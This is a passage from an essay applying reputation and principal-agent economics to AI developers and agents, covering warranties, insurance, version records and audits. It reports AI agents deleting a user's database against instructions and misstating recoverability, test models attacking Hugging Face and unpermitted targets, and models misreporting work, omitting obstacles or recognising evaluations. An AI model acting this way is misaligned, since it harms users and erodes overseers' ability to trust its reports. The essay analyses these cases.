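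Others want to give AI systems legal rights. Redwood Research mentions several discussions of this idea, including work by Salib and Goldstein, which argues that property rights would give AI systems less reason to turn to violence. A court-enforced right has a clear advantage given Levin's limit, because the AI would no longer depend on the developer's goodwill. Property would also give an AI something to lose, which today's agents lack. But a court could enforce only what it could verify, and an AI's promise not to sabotage anything would be as hard to verify as before.

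In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Tom Davidson and a co-author note that AI systems will probably work without a wage because that is their default behaviour. They think computing power could replace money in economists' models if an AI wanted more of it. The AI would then earn a rent in computing power, which it could lose. They also point out that AI systems are easy to copy, so a principal could make several identical systems compete for a task and pick the one that demanded least. This competition would keep the rent small, which saves the principal money but leaves the agent with little to lose.

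Davidson and his co-author doubt that a bargain without a court would last once AI systems became too powerful for the police or the army to restrain. Instead of bargaining, such a system could copy itself to do a task, force people to do it, or work with other AI systems. As the AI's alternatives improve, the surplus in Levin's formula shrinks, and so does the largest promise either side can believe. This is why Redwood Research wants to make its offers while the AI still has few alternatives.

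## Can the developer's reputation stand in for the agent's?

An AI agent may have no future to protect, but the company that trained its model usually does. The developer has customers, income and a reputation, and it decides how carefully to test each model before release. If the developer fears losing business and can control what the agent does, customers don't need the agent itself to have anything to lose.

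### Why a firm pays to keep its name

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when a firm would supply the quality it promised if no court could make it do so. They assume conditions that favour honesty. Customers know which firm made each product and tell one another at once about a bad one, and a firm that cheats loses all its future sales and cannot return under a new name. Even so, a firm that earns no rent cheats. Customers foresee this and pay only for the lowest quality they can check before buying.

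A higher price solves the problem. Suppose a company sells yearly subscriptions to an AI agent, and serving a customer costs it $100 a year if it checks the agent's work properly and $80 if it doesn't. Dropping the checks saves $20 once, but if customers find out, the company loses its profit on them in every later year. At a price of $101, that profit is $1 a year per customer, which is worth $20 today at an interest rate of 5%, so $101 is just enough to keep the company honest. The price has to be higher if customers might never find out.

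| Chance that customers find out | Lowest price that keeps the company honest |
|---|---|
| 100% | $101 |
| 50% | $102 |
| 10% | $110 |
| 1% | $200 |

Klein and Leffler expected the extra profit to attract rivals. These rivals cannot win customers by cutting prices, because customers would conclude that a firm with low prices had no reason to be honest. They compete instead by spending on things they could not resell if they left the business, such as advertising. This spending can reassure customers, because the firm needs years of repeat sales to earn it back. An AI developer's brand is an asset of this kind. The developer's computing capacity is a weaker guarantee if it could sell that capacity to someone else.

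A firm's managers may leave before they face the consequences of cheating. Kreps (1990), in *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory*, dealt with this by separating a firm's name from the people who act under it. An owner who will soon retire still has a reason to be honest, because she can sell the name only if she has not abused it. A developer's name also outlasts its models. Customers will partly judge the next version by the current one, even if the developer will withdraw the current one next week.

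### Who pays when a software project overruns

Clients of Indian software firms seem to have acted on this kind of reputation. Banerjee and Duflo (2000), in *Reputation Effects and the Limits of Contracting*, collected data on 230 projects in which 125 firms wrote customised software. Olken (2008), in *Firms and Contracts Lecture 1*, explains that such work is hard to govern by contract because nobody knows how difficult a program will be until the work begins, and each side can blame the other when it runs late.

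Under a fixed-price contract, the software firm pays for any overrun, so the client has less reason to keep its requests reasonable. Software firms prefer time-and-materials contracts, under which the client pays for overruns, but Banerjee and Duflo's model predicts that clients will accept these only from firms they trust. Clients might trust a firm they have hired before, or an older firm, since a firm that never wins repeat business is unlikely to survive long.

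Banerjee and Duflo found that both the original contract and the outcome after renegotiation varied with characteristics that plausibly reflect reputation, even after they controlled for differences between projects, clients and firms. But an older firm may be more skilled as well as more honest, and better terms for trusted firms don't prove that firms behaved well to get those terms.

Buyers of AI agents often accept time-and-materials billing, which Banerjee and Duflo expected clients to reserve for trusted firms. Charging by the token is in effect this kind of billing. If the agent spends an hour repeating a failed step, the customer pays for that hour.

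### One name, many workers

A customer rarely knows which employee did the work. Tirole (1993), in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, observes that a car buyer doesn't know the names of the people who built the car, yet cares about the brand. The brand gives those employees a reason to do good work because the manufacturer sees more of their work than the buyer does and can dismiss them. If the manufacturer couldn't see their work either, no employee would have a reason to protect the brand.

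Tirole's formal model has three types of people. Some are always honest, some always cheat, and the rest do whatever pays. Clients give a valuable task to people they trust and a safer, less valuable one to people they don't. Suppose that an opportunist earns *B* from the valuable task and *b* from the safer one, and gains *G* whenever she cheats. Once she has cheated, each later client learns of it with probability *x*. If *x* is the same however often she cheats, honesty pays when

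*G* ≤ *δ* × *x* × (*B* − *b*)

With a gain of 1 from cheating, a difference of 4 between the tasks and a discount factor of 0.9, the chance of discovery must be at least 0.28 to deter cheating.

Clients reward a worker's honesty by trusting her with the better task. If they expect almost everyone to cheat, they give the safer task even to a newcomer with a clean record. She gains nothing by staying honest, so she cheats, as clients expected. Tirole shows that one bad episode can push a group into this state permanently, because the people who cheated have no good reputation left to protect and clients cannot tell newcomers apart from them. A brief crackdown may not help, because trust returns only after several periods without cheating.

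An AI developer resembles the car manufacturer in some ways. If it hosts the model, it can compare complaints from thousands of customers and withdraw or retrain a bad version, or cut off a careless operator. Customers benefit from this selection even if the threat of withdrawal has no effect on the model's behavior.

In Tirole's terms, the whole AI industry might also share one reputation. Trent's (2026) opinion piece *When One AI Company Stumbles, Trust in All AI Suffers* argues that the public treats AI as a single category and blames all of it for one company's failure. If he is right, a careful developer pays the full cost of its care but shares the reward with careless rivals.

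### Who takes the blame

Klein and Leffler assume that customers know whose product failed. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt this for AI agents. It documents 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025, using public information and correspondence with the developers. Nearly all of them ran on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models.

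HubSpot, which sells business software, lets customers build agents by filling in templates, and the agents run on OpenAI's models. Staufer and colleagues call such an agent a joint product of the platform and the business that sets it up. Neither can fully see what the other contributed.

Suppose customers cannot tell whether the business, HubSpot or OpenAI was at fault, so they blame all three equally. A company that drops its checks then keeps the whole $20 saving but bears only a third of the loss. In the subscription example, this raises the lowest honest price from $101 to $103, even if every failure becomes public. Blame is clearer when one company supplies everything, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT Agent, but most agents depend on another company's model.

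### Whether bad news gets out

Staufer and colleagues found no published internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about third-party testing for 23. An agent's risks depend on its tools, memory and permissions as well as its model, but only four agents had a safety document separate from the one for the underlying model. Nine agents had published capability scores, often without any evidence about safety.

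Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents themselves, and a company that published no test documents may still have run tests and kept good results private. But customers cannot pay more for checks they cannot see, so the company earns no premium for those results.

The large developers disclosed the most. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was the only agent with information in all eight safety categories, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI had information in one. This fits Klein and Leffler's theory, since a company with a valuable name gains more from proving that it deserves its reputation. Large companies also face more pressure from governments and the press, which could produce the same pattern.

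Even companies that publish a lot choose what to publish. Staufer and colleagues found known incidents or reported security concerns for eight of the 30 agents. Customers of the other 22 cannot tell whether those agents had no problems or had problems that nobody reported.

### Whether customers can leave

Nine of the 30 agents let users choose between models from different providers, so a business that loses confidence in one developer can switch models without rebuilding its agent. But a customer who distrusted all three main model families would find few alternatives.

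Business customers do shift their spending between AI developers. Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says* cites an analysis of about 120,000 companies that use OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools, done by OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. At the start of 2026, three-quarters of what these companies spent on the two developers went to Anthropic, but by September the split was roughly even. According to Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a blog post based on a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI's share reached nearly 60% after it launched GPT-6 and then fell back to the mid-30s.

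These swings show that a developer can lose much of its business within weeks. However, the customers seem to have switched to whichever model was better. The risk of losing them gives a developer reason to avoid bad conduct only if they would also leave over bad conduct.

### Replit's deleted database

Replit sells an AI agent that writes and runs software for people who may not be programmers. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with it and had told it to make no further changes without his permission. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then wrongly told him that he could not recover the data.

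Lemkin described all this on X as it happened. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied there within days that the deletion was unacceptable. He said Replit had begun to separate development databases from live ones automatically, so that an agent working on a program could not damage the data the program's customers relied on. Replit was also working on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change their code, and Masad offered Lemkin a refund.

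Conditions in this case were unusually favorable for reputation to work. The person harmed was a customer with a large audience, the product carried Replit's name, and Replit could fix the cause even though it builds its agent on other companies' models. The fix protected every customer at once, whereas a human worker who learns from a mistake improves only her own work. Masad may have acted out of professional pride as much as fear of losing business. A customer with no audience might have waited longer for the same fix.

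### OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI's reputation faced a harder test in July 2026, when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, reported a security breach. On 21 July, OpenAI said its own unreleased models had caused the breach during a test of their hacking abilities (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, 2026). Hugging Face then asked for complete records of what the agents had done and $100 million worth of computing power. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July (Constantin, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, 2026).

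In Klein and Leffler's model, when a firm cheats its customers, they punish it by buying elsewhere. Hugging Face was a bystander harmed during a test, while people who paid for ChatGPT received the service they expected. OpenAI would lose sales over the attack only if its customers cared how it treated others or feared that its agents might harm them too.

More incidents came to light over the following two months. In mid-September, OpenAI introduced a framework for reporting cases in which its models misbehaved and disclosed six more cases (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). On 25 September it said that the affected websites included some run by governments, universities and public agencies. It also said it had notified "dozens of third parties", according to Marcus (2026) in *OpenAI’s security fiasco explodes*. Marcus, a persistent critic of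 the company, accused it of slow and partial disclosure and objected to its calling the attacks "interactions". Much of what the public knows comes from OpenAI's own review, so its reputation depends partly on how much it chooses to reveal.

OpenAI also made costly changes. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company had paused some of its training for two weeks. In September it paused training of its latest models, according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026), and it shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Concern for its reputation may explain these decisions, but OpenAI had other reasons, including the danger of a further attack and the attention of officials. Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into the breach. The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating several AI developers,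 though Axios reported that its inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

OpenAI's revenue was weaker evidence that customers didn't mind than it first seemed, because one of the reported figures was misleading. In August, press reports put its annualised revenue, a projection of a year's income from current sales, above $40 billion, and in late September unnamed sources put it near $70 billion. Freedom Bunker recounts that the Financial Times corrected the second figure to about $50 billion in October, and that the gap came from counting partners' gross revenue. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, later also gave a figure close to $50 billion for the end of September.

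Growth then stopped. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), which carries the Wall Street Journal's report, annualised revenue was again $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook for the quarter. People familiar with the matter largely blamed the weak reception of a new model, GPT-6.2. Forlini (2026) also linked the slowdown to that model in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*.

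The incidents may have harmed OpenAI despite its rise to $50 billion. It might have grown faster without them, and the popular GPT-6 arrived in the same months. The rise is also consistent with reputation having disciplined the company, because a developer that paused training for fear of losing customers might lose none. It is just as hard to tell whether the autumn stall was a punishment, because a disappointing model would have the same effect.

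The incidents may even have helped some sales, because they showed that AI agents are skilled at breaking into computers, and companies buy that skill to test their own defences. Mint reports that JPMorgan Chase increased its spending with OpenAI and gained access to its models for cybersecurity. As of early December 2026, no large customer appears to have said publicly that it had left over the incidents.

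Investors did become more cautious. OpenAI's latest funding round valued it at $1.25 trillion, below the $1.4 trillion it had sought. Mint attributes the shortfall to general nervousness about AI investments. If the incidents caused even a small part of that $150 billion gap, that part would far exceed the $100 million worth of computing power Hugging Face had asked for.

### Making the loss definite

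If a company offers a warranty, a customer can claim payment for a failure even when nobody else hears about it. In the subscription example, with a price of $101 and a one-in-ten chance that customers find out, skipping the checks saves the company $20 and costs it only $2 in expected damage to its reputation. Suppose the company also promises $60 for any failure caused by missing checks, and a customer would have a 30% chance of proving her claim. The warranty adds an expected cost of $18, bringing the total to $20, which is just enough to deter the company without raising the price to $110.

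Klein and Leffler note that warranties are "not costless", because the parties have to define failure and may have to prove it in court. They suggest that reputation may be the cheapest way of "guaranteeing the guarantee". The difficulty of defining and proving failure helps to explain which promises AI companies make. In 2023, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over their AI products' output. Anyone can verify that a copyright lawsuit has been filed, but it is much harder to establish whether an agent gave careful advice, and developers' standard terms have generally promised little about that.

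Some sellers avoid the question of fault by charging only for results. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, launched its Fin agent in 2023 at $0.99 for each query it resolved. As with a fixed-price software project, the seller bears the cost of failed attempts. But the seller has a reason to count a query as resolved when the customer has given up.

Legal liability can protect people who never signed a contract, such as the victims of an attack by someone else's agent. It can also settle who is responsible. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline, which had chosen to use the chatbot and could correct it, to pay only about C$812.

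The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive goes further for products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes the manufacturer liable for harm from a defect even without proof of negligence. Victims are more likely to succeed because courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, and it excludes data used for professional purposes, so it would not help the dental practice whose agent wiped its mail server.

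Insurance turns an uncertain future loss into a regular bill. An insurer that examines an agent before covering it may notice missing checks that customers cannot see, and charge a higher premium. In 2025 the insurance start-up Armilla launched cover through Lloyd's of London for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. Both sides must agree at the outset how to measure performance, so this kind of cover is better suited to a tool that answers thousands of similar questions than to an agent that does unusual jobs.

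Insurance also weakens discipline if the price does not depend on the company's conduct, because the insurer then pays for the company's carelessness. And insurers may not want to cover AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that excluded claims related to AI. Insurers normally rely on their customers' accidents being mostly independent, but when thousands of businesses run the same model, one flaw could make them all claim at once. An exclusion returns the risk to the company that uses the agent. This gives the company a reason to be careful, but a victim gets nothing if the company cannot pay.

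### Do large companies have more to lose?

A company worth more than a trillion dollars has far more to lose by cheating than an engineer who would lose $3,000 a year, but it also has more to gain. In the subscription example, the $20 saving and the lost profit are both amounts per customer, so a company with a million customers has no more reason to be honest than one with a thousand.

Size does help when the cost of care is fixed. Suppose that testing a new model costs $10 million however many people use it, and that each customer brings in $5 of profit a year, worth $100 today. A developer with a million customers has $100 million to lose, so a 10% chance of being caught skipping the tests is enough to make it run them. A developer with 10,000 customers has only $1 million to lose, and would skip the tests even if it were certain to be caught. Klein and Leffler suggest that size might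 also help because people who exchange news about a product are more likely to have bought it from the same firm if the firm is large, so they notice sooner that it has cheated.

The case for large companies is therefore strongest for tests that a developer runs once before release. It is weaker for safeguards that cost money on every task, such as having a person review an agent's actions. It is weaker still if caution delays a launch, because the gain from reaching the market first also grows with the size of the market.

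Whether the company earns a profit now also matters. OpenAI loses far more money than Anthropic, according to the Hindustan Times, and has committed to around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. Most of what it could lose is profit that investors expect it to make later. A company that urgently needs new money, or is preparing to sell shares to the public, may care more about the next few months than the distant future. That would make it less patient than its size suggests, although the same investors might punish it for a scandal.

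Customers may also forgive a developer. In experiments described in Business Record's *University Research*, firms were more likely to cheat when they knew they could later repair their reputation through reforms. The problem was worse when the owners managed the firm themselves. New safety rules after an incident can protect customers, but a developer that expects them to restore its reputation has less to fear from the next incident.

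Decisions about testing also rest with people inside the company. A manager who skips a test to meet a launch date may collect a bonus and move to another firm before anything goes wrong. Concern for her career can restrain her, since a human worker's record follows her, but only if someone can trace the failure to her decision.

Finally, no company can lose more than it has. A developer worth $1.25 trillion might be careful about harms of a few billion dollars. But if a failure could do ten times as much damage as the company is worth, its owners would still lose only the value of their shares, so nine-tenths of the damage would have no effect on how much they spent on preventing it.

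## Can a model's version history serve as a track record?

A principal who doubts that the developer has enough to lose can look instead at how its models have behaved so far, much as the factory owner reads an engineer's employment history and checks her references before hiring her. A model has a comparable record, which includes system cards, the reports that developers publish on its safety tests.

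| Part of the record | Closest part of a work history | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Release notes | List of past jobs | Developer |
| System card | Reference | Developer |
| Benchmark results | Exam marks | Developer or independent testers |
| Incident reports | Disciplinary record | Developer, victims or journalists |
| Logs of the agent's work | The employer's own file | Operator or principal |

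A developer is trying to sell the model its system card describes, whereas a former boss usually has nothing to gain from an engineer's next job. The developer can also edit the card later. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on three dates in the first month, and one revision corrected health scores that came from a misconfigured test.

An outsider also cannot tell from several years of system cards how much safer the models have become. OpenAI warns that scores in older cards are generally not comparable with new ones, because its tests, graders and policies change. When a new card lists an older model for comparison, the figures may come from a later version of that model than the one OpenAI launched. OpenAI also drops tests that recent models nearly always pass.

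A principal's own logs avoid most of these problems, because they cover the tasks the principal cares about.

### Three thousand clean tasks

Suppose the dental practice replaces the agent that wiped its mail server with a new one, which answers patients' emails and books appointments. The new agent completes 3,000 tasks without a serious failure, such as sending one patient's records to another. If its failure rate were 0.1% or higher, the chance of a run without one would be at most 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The practice can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%.

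Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. After *n* clean tasks, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16%. Even the clean record is compatible with a rate of 0.1%, which would mean about ten serious failures in 10,000 tasks.

The rule assumes the tasks were independent. If the 3,000 tasks were 100 different requests that patients repeated with small changes, the practice would learn little more from them than from 100 tasks, and the limit would be nearer 3%. The rule also assumes the practice notices every failure. If it would have spotted only half of them, the limit doubles to 0.2%.

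Most importantly, the rule assumes that future tasks will resemble past ones. Suppose that only 30 of the 3,000 tasks involved deleting anything. For deletions, the clean record shows only that the failure rate is below about 10%. The practice might still let the agent tidy up its whole archive, based on a record that consists almost entirely of appointments. Attackers make this worse, because someone who hides malicious instructions in an email will look for a kind of request the agent has not met before.

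OpenAI similarly noted that GPT-6 Astra's lack of failures in one of its tests did not establish that the model would be reliable in other settings. OpenAI had given the model some of the hardest problems from a set of hacking exercises and planted an easier target, which the model had no permission to attack, in the surrounding test equipment. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of attempts at its highest reasoning setting, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI added the note to GPT-6 Astra's card six days after the launch.

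An update to the model weakens the evidence further. If the practice thinks that only a tenth of its record still applies to the new version, the 3,000 tasks count as 300 and the limit rises to about 1%. Medical statisticians sometimes discount data from earlier trials in the same way.

But the fraction is a guess, and many updates will either leave an agent's conduct on a given task unchanged or change it a lot. The practice could instead estimate the chance that the update made the agent worse. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that the failure rate has risen from 0.1% to 1%. If the new version then completes 300 tasks without a serious failure, that chance falls below 1%, because a version with the higher failure rate would manage such a run only about one time in twenty. Smaller deteriorations are much harder to rule out. If the possible rise were to 0.3%, the same 300 tasks would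 lower the chance only to about 6%.

### New versions under old names

The practice may not have time to build such a record. At 40 tasks a working day, the agent would need 15 weeks to complete 3,000. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, less than eleven weeks later. Smaller models change even faster. OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the Astra card on 22 September, and its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) describes an update to both on 7 October. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists another update to Luna on 29 October.

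A version change is easy to miss if the name stays the same. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT users an updated GPT-5.6 Sol, while people using its coding tool Codex kept the earlier one. OpenAI calls these the August and July versions in *GPT-5.6* (2026). Two colleagues comparing their experience of "GPT-5.6 Sol" that week might have been discussing different models.

The same document lists three versions of GPT-5.5 Instant, the previous default model in ChatGPT. In difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, 83.9% of the launch version's messages complied with OpenAI's policies, rising to 85.2% after an update in May and 96.7% after another in June. The August GPT-5.6 Sol, which replaced GPT-5.5 Instant for paying users, scored 90.1%, so the share of messages that broke the rules tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI called the decline statistically significant, but said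 it had seen no increase in harmful responses when it tried the model with real users. Because the test uses hard cases, the percentages do not describe ordinary conversations.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) had found this kind of drift years earlier in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Asked whether a number was prime, the March version was right 84% of the time and the June version 51%. The cheaper GPT-3.5 improved on the same task over the same period. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, partly because the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code.

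The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that a change in behaviour is not the same as a loss of ability. A person can delete the formatting marks around GPT-4's code in a second. But software that ran the code automatically would have stopped working, so the distinction made little difference to a company that relied on such software. Some changes show up only in tone. An update in April 2025 made GPT-4o so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

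### Does the provider serve the model it names?

Even a version that never changes can behave differently from week to week, because its behaviour also depends on the computers that run it. In September 2025, Anthropic described three faults that had made its Claude models worse during August and early September. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different configuration. It affected 0.8% of those requests at first, but after a routine change to how the company spread its traffic, it affected 16% in the worst hour. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic said that it never lowers quality because of demand, and that its own tests had missed the problems users were reporting.

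A dishonest provider could also degrade a model on purpose by answering some requests with a cheaper one. Gao, Liang and Guestrin's *Model Equality Testing* compared answers from 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in 2024 with answers from the weights Meta had published, and found measurable differences at 11 of them. These differences need not mean fraud, since a provider may round off a model's weights to save memory, but customers of those 11 services were relying on the record of a slightly different system.

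According to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), an audit should rarely accuse an honest provider, rarely miss a model substitution, and still work when the provider tries to evade it. This is difficult for outsiders. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that they usually see only what an ordinary user sees, and that methods based on output style alone are not very robust against realistic kinds of substitution.

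Substitution is hardest to detect when a provider uses a cheaper model for only a fraction of requests, since no single answer is enough to prove it. Honest providers also run the same model in different ways, so an auditor can easily mistake a harmless difference for a swap. *API-TAIL* (2026) proposes a test that looks for individual answers that the named model would be unlikely to write at any normal setting. It was evaluated on nearly 144,000 responses, including responses from 26 honest services and from substitute models. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% at each honest service. When a substitute answered 10% of requests, the test caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

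This is a large improvement, because tests that tolerated the same honest variation could not detect a 10% substitution from 200 requests. But a customer who ran the test every week on an honest service might still get three or four false alarms a year. The evaluation also used open models, whose weights anyone can download for comparison, while a customer of GPT-6 Astra has no such copy.

### The same weights with different instructions

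The dental practice hired a configured agent, so the agent's record depends on the software firm's instructions and tools as well as on the model. OpenAI's tests of its models in simulated workplaces give an idea of how much the instructions matter. The models used email, browsers and sales software to do deliberately confusing tasks, with and without a written policy that told them when to stop and ask for approval. OpenAI counted how often a model did something nobody had asked for, such as disclosing data or making an unauthorised payment.

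| Model | Unwanted outcomes without the policy | Unwanted outcomes with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy more than halved the rate for each of the three older models without changing their weights. An operator who removed it to spare customers constant approval requests would lose most of that benefit, even though the model's name and version would be the same. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better than GPT-5.6 Luna without the policy and slightly worse with it, so a record from one set-up could lead a principal to choose the wrong model for another.

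Settings can affect a model's reliability as much as instructions do. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that, on prompts OpenAI chose because they cause mistakes, GPT-6.1 Terra made errors 16.7% of the time at low reasoning effort and 4.3% at maximum effort. An operator who lowers reasoning effort to save money therefore gets a less reliable agent.

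### GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6 Astra had an excellent record on staying within its instructions. OpenAI called it "our most aligned model" in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. It also misrepresented its work on coding tasks only a quarter as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. A principal who trusted the Astra line in September 2026 would have expected the next version to be at least as good.

On 28 September, 25 days after the launch, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor*. The report did not name the evaluations or specify how much worse the model did. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain as saying the model "didn't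 quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation, or on telling users what it had done. GPT-6 Astra had improved greatly in these areas.

The decline may have been a side effect of making the model more useful. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was better at complex tasks and less likely to give up early, but also more likely to carry on without asking permission or to use outside tools when this was unsafe. Jain said it was hard to balance persistence with staying within limits. If the decline did come from this trade-off, any update that makes an agent more persistent could damage its record on permissions, however good that record was.

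A person's conduct last year helps predict her conduct this year because she is the same person. GPT-6.1 Astra came from further training, so hiring it based on GPT-6 Astra's record would have been more like hiring a school's next graduate because the last one did well. The school's history is some evidence of how well it teaches, but the next graduate can still be much worse than the last.

Models that share a version number can also behave differently. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra in October, and Help Net Security reports that it was more likely than GPT-5.6 Terra to stay within scope and to be honest about its limitations. The two GPT-6.1 models therefore changed in opposite directions from their predecessors.

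GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, after OpenAI had worked "to establish stronger safeguards", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). According to OpenAI's summary of the results, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. It was also less resistant at first to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, so OpenAI adjusted it. Honest reporting had therefore slipped in two successive versions, one of which OpenAI released.

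OpenAI's testing kept GPT-6.1 Astra from customers, which is a reason to trust the company's screening. But the same screening makes a line of models look more consistent than it is, because developers rarely announce that they have shelved a model for safety reasons, and customers normally see only the versions that passed. The public record is a fair guide to released models, but it understates how much behavior can change from one round of training to the next.

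### Pinning, notice and re-testing

A customer can avoid some of these problems by pinning a version, which means asking the provider for one dated set of weights instead of whichever version currently carries the name. Chen, Zaharia and Zou could compare March with June because OpenAI let customers request either version. Pinning protects the record against silent updates, but not against faults in the provider's servers, a dishonest provider, or the operator's own changes. Customers who run an open model on their own computers have more control and can keep a version as long as they like.

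Pinning a version also preserves its faults. In OpenAI's tests of attacks hidden in web pages and other outside material, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra 99.79%. A customer who stayed with Sol for its long record would have kept a model on which such attacks succeeded about 18 times as often as on Astra. For an agent that reads email from strangers, that difference could easily matter more than the evidence lost by upgrading.

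Providers eventually withdraw old versions, so customers need notice. In 2025, Anthropic's policy promised at least 60 days' notice before it retired a publicly released model. In that time the dental practice could run the new version alongside the old one and have it draft replies without sending them. Sixty days include about 43 working days, which would produce 1,700 tasks. If none went wrong, the practice could put the new version's failure rate below about 0.18%. Notice helps less with accidental changes, because the provider has to know about a change before it can warn anyone. Anthropic's first fault began on 5 August 2025, and the company explained it publicly only in mid-September.

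Re-testing a new version gives it its own record before it inherits the old version's permissions. OpenAI, for example, simulated how GPT-6 Astra would have handled more than 54,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. Astra received about 53% fewer flags for more serious misconduct than GPT-5.6 Sol. For an earlier model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI used conversations with its predecessor to predict that 99.9534% of outputs would comply with its harassment policy (about one violation in 2,100 outputs).

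A smaller operator could replay its own logs in the same way, though it would need a copy of its mail server or booking system for the new version to act on. OpenAI's graders judged misconduct by reading the model's written reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning, so some of the 53% fall might come from misconduct that was harder to see. OpenAI treats the simulation as an extra signal, because its employees' tasks differ from its customers'.

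Re-testing catches large changes but easily misses small ones. If the failure rate doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, the practice would need to run about 23,500 tasks on each version for an 80% chance of noticing. It therefore makes sense to return permissions in stages, according to the harm a failure could do. After 300 clean tasks, the new version might draft replies for a receptionist to check, since a 1% failure rate is tolerable when someone reads every message. After 3,000, it might send routine replies itself. Permission to delete the archive should depend on a backup, because no record the practice could realistically collect would make an unrecoverable mistake acceptable.

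### Selection without discipline

A version's record can support the selection effect, for example by letting a principal see that a new version is worse than the old one. Fixed weights help because a version cannot become less careful after it receives a good reference.

The record does little to discipline the version itself. OpenAI kept GPT-6 Astra, which had no way to benefit from its good results, and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had no chance to behave better after it failed. Any pressure from customers fell on the company.

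When a model's record consists mostly of tests, a developer that releases the highest-scoring version may unintentionally favour models that behave well only when they recognise a test. According to the summary that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing when it was being evaluated. Logs of ordinary work are less prone to this problem because the agent has less reason to suspect a test. A new customer has no such logs and must rely on other users' reports.

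## Can user ratings keep AI agents in line?

On eBay, sellers with better ratings tend to get higher prices, but they may also take better photographs or stock better goods. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, separated the effect of ratings from these advantages by working with a postcard dealer who had a score above 2,000 and only one negative rating. He sorted vintage postcards into 200 matched pairs of lots. A random device decided which lot in each pair he sold under his usual name and which under one of seven new names with no record.

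Buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more when he used his established name, or about $1.23 on a typical lot. The estimate is only just statistically significant, and part of it may come from loyal customers, who made up a larger share of the bidders under his usual name. In the deterrence formula, this premium is the rent that a good rating protects. If the dealer could gain $10 by sending a damaged card, he would lose money by cheating only if it cost him the premium on more than eight later sales.

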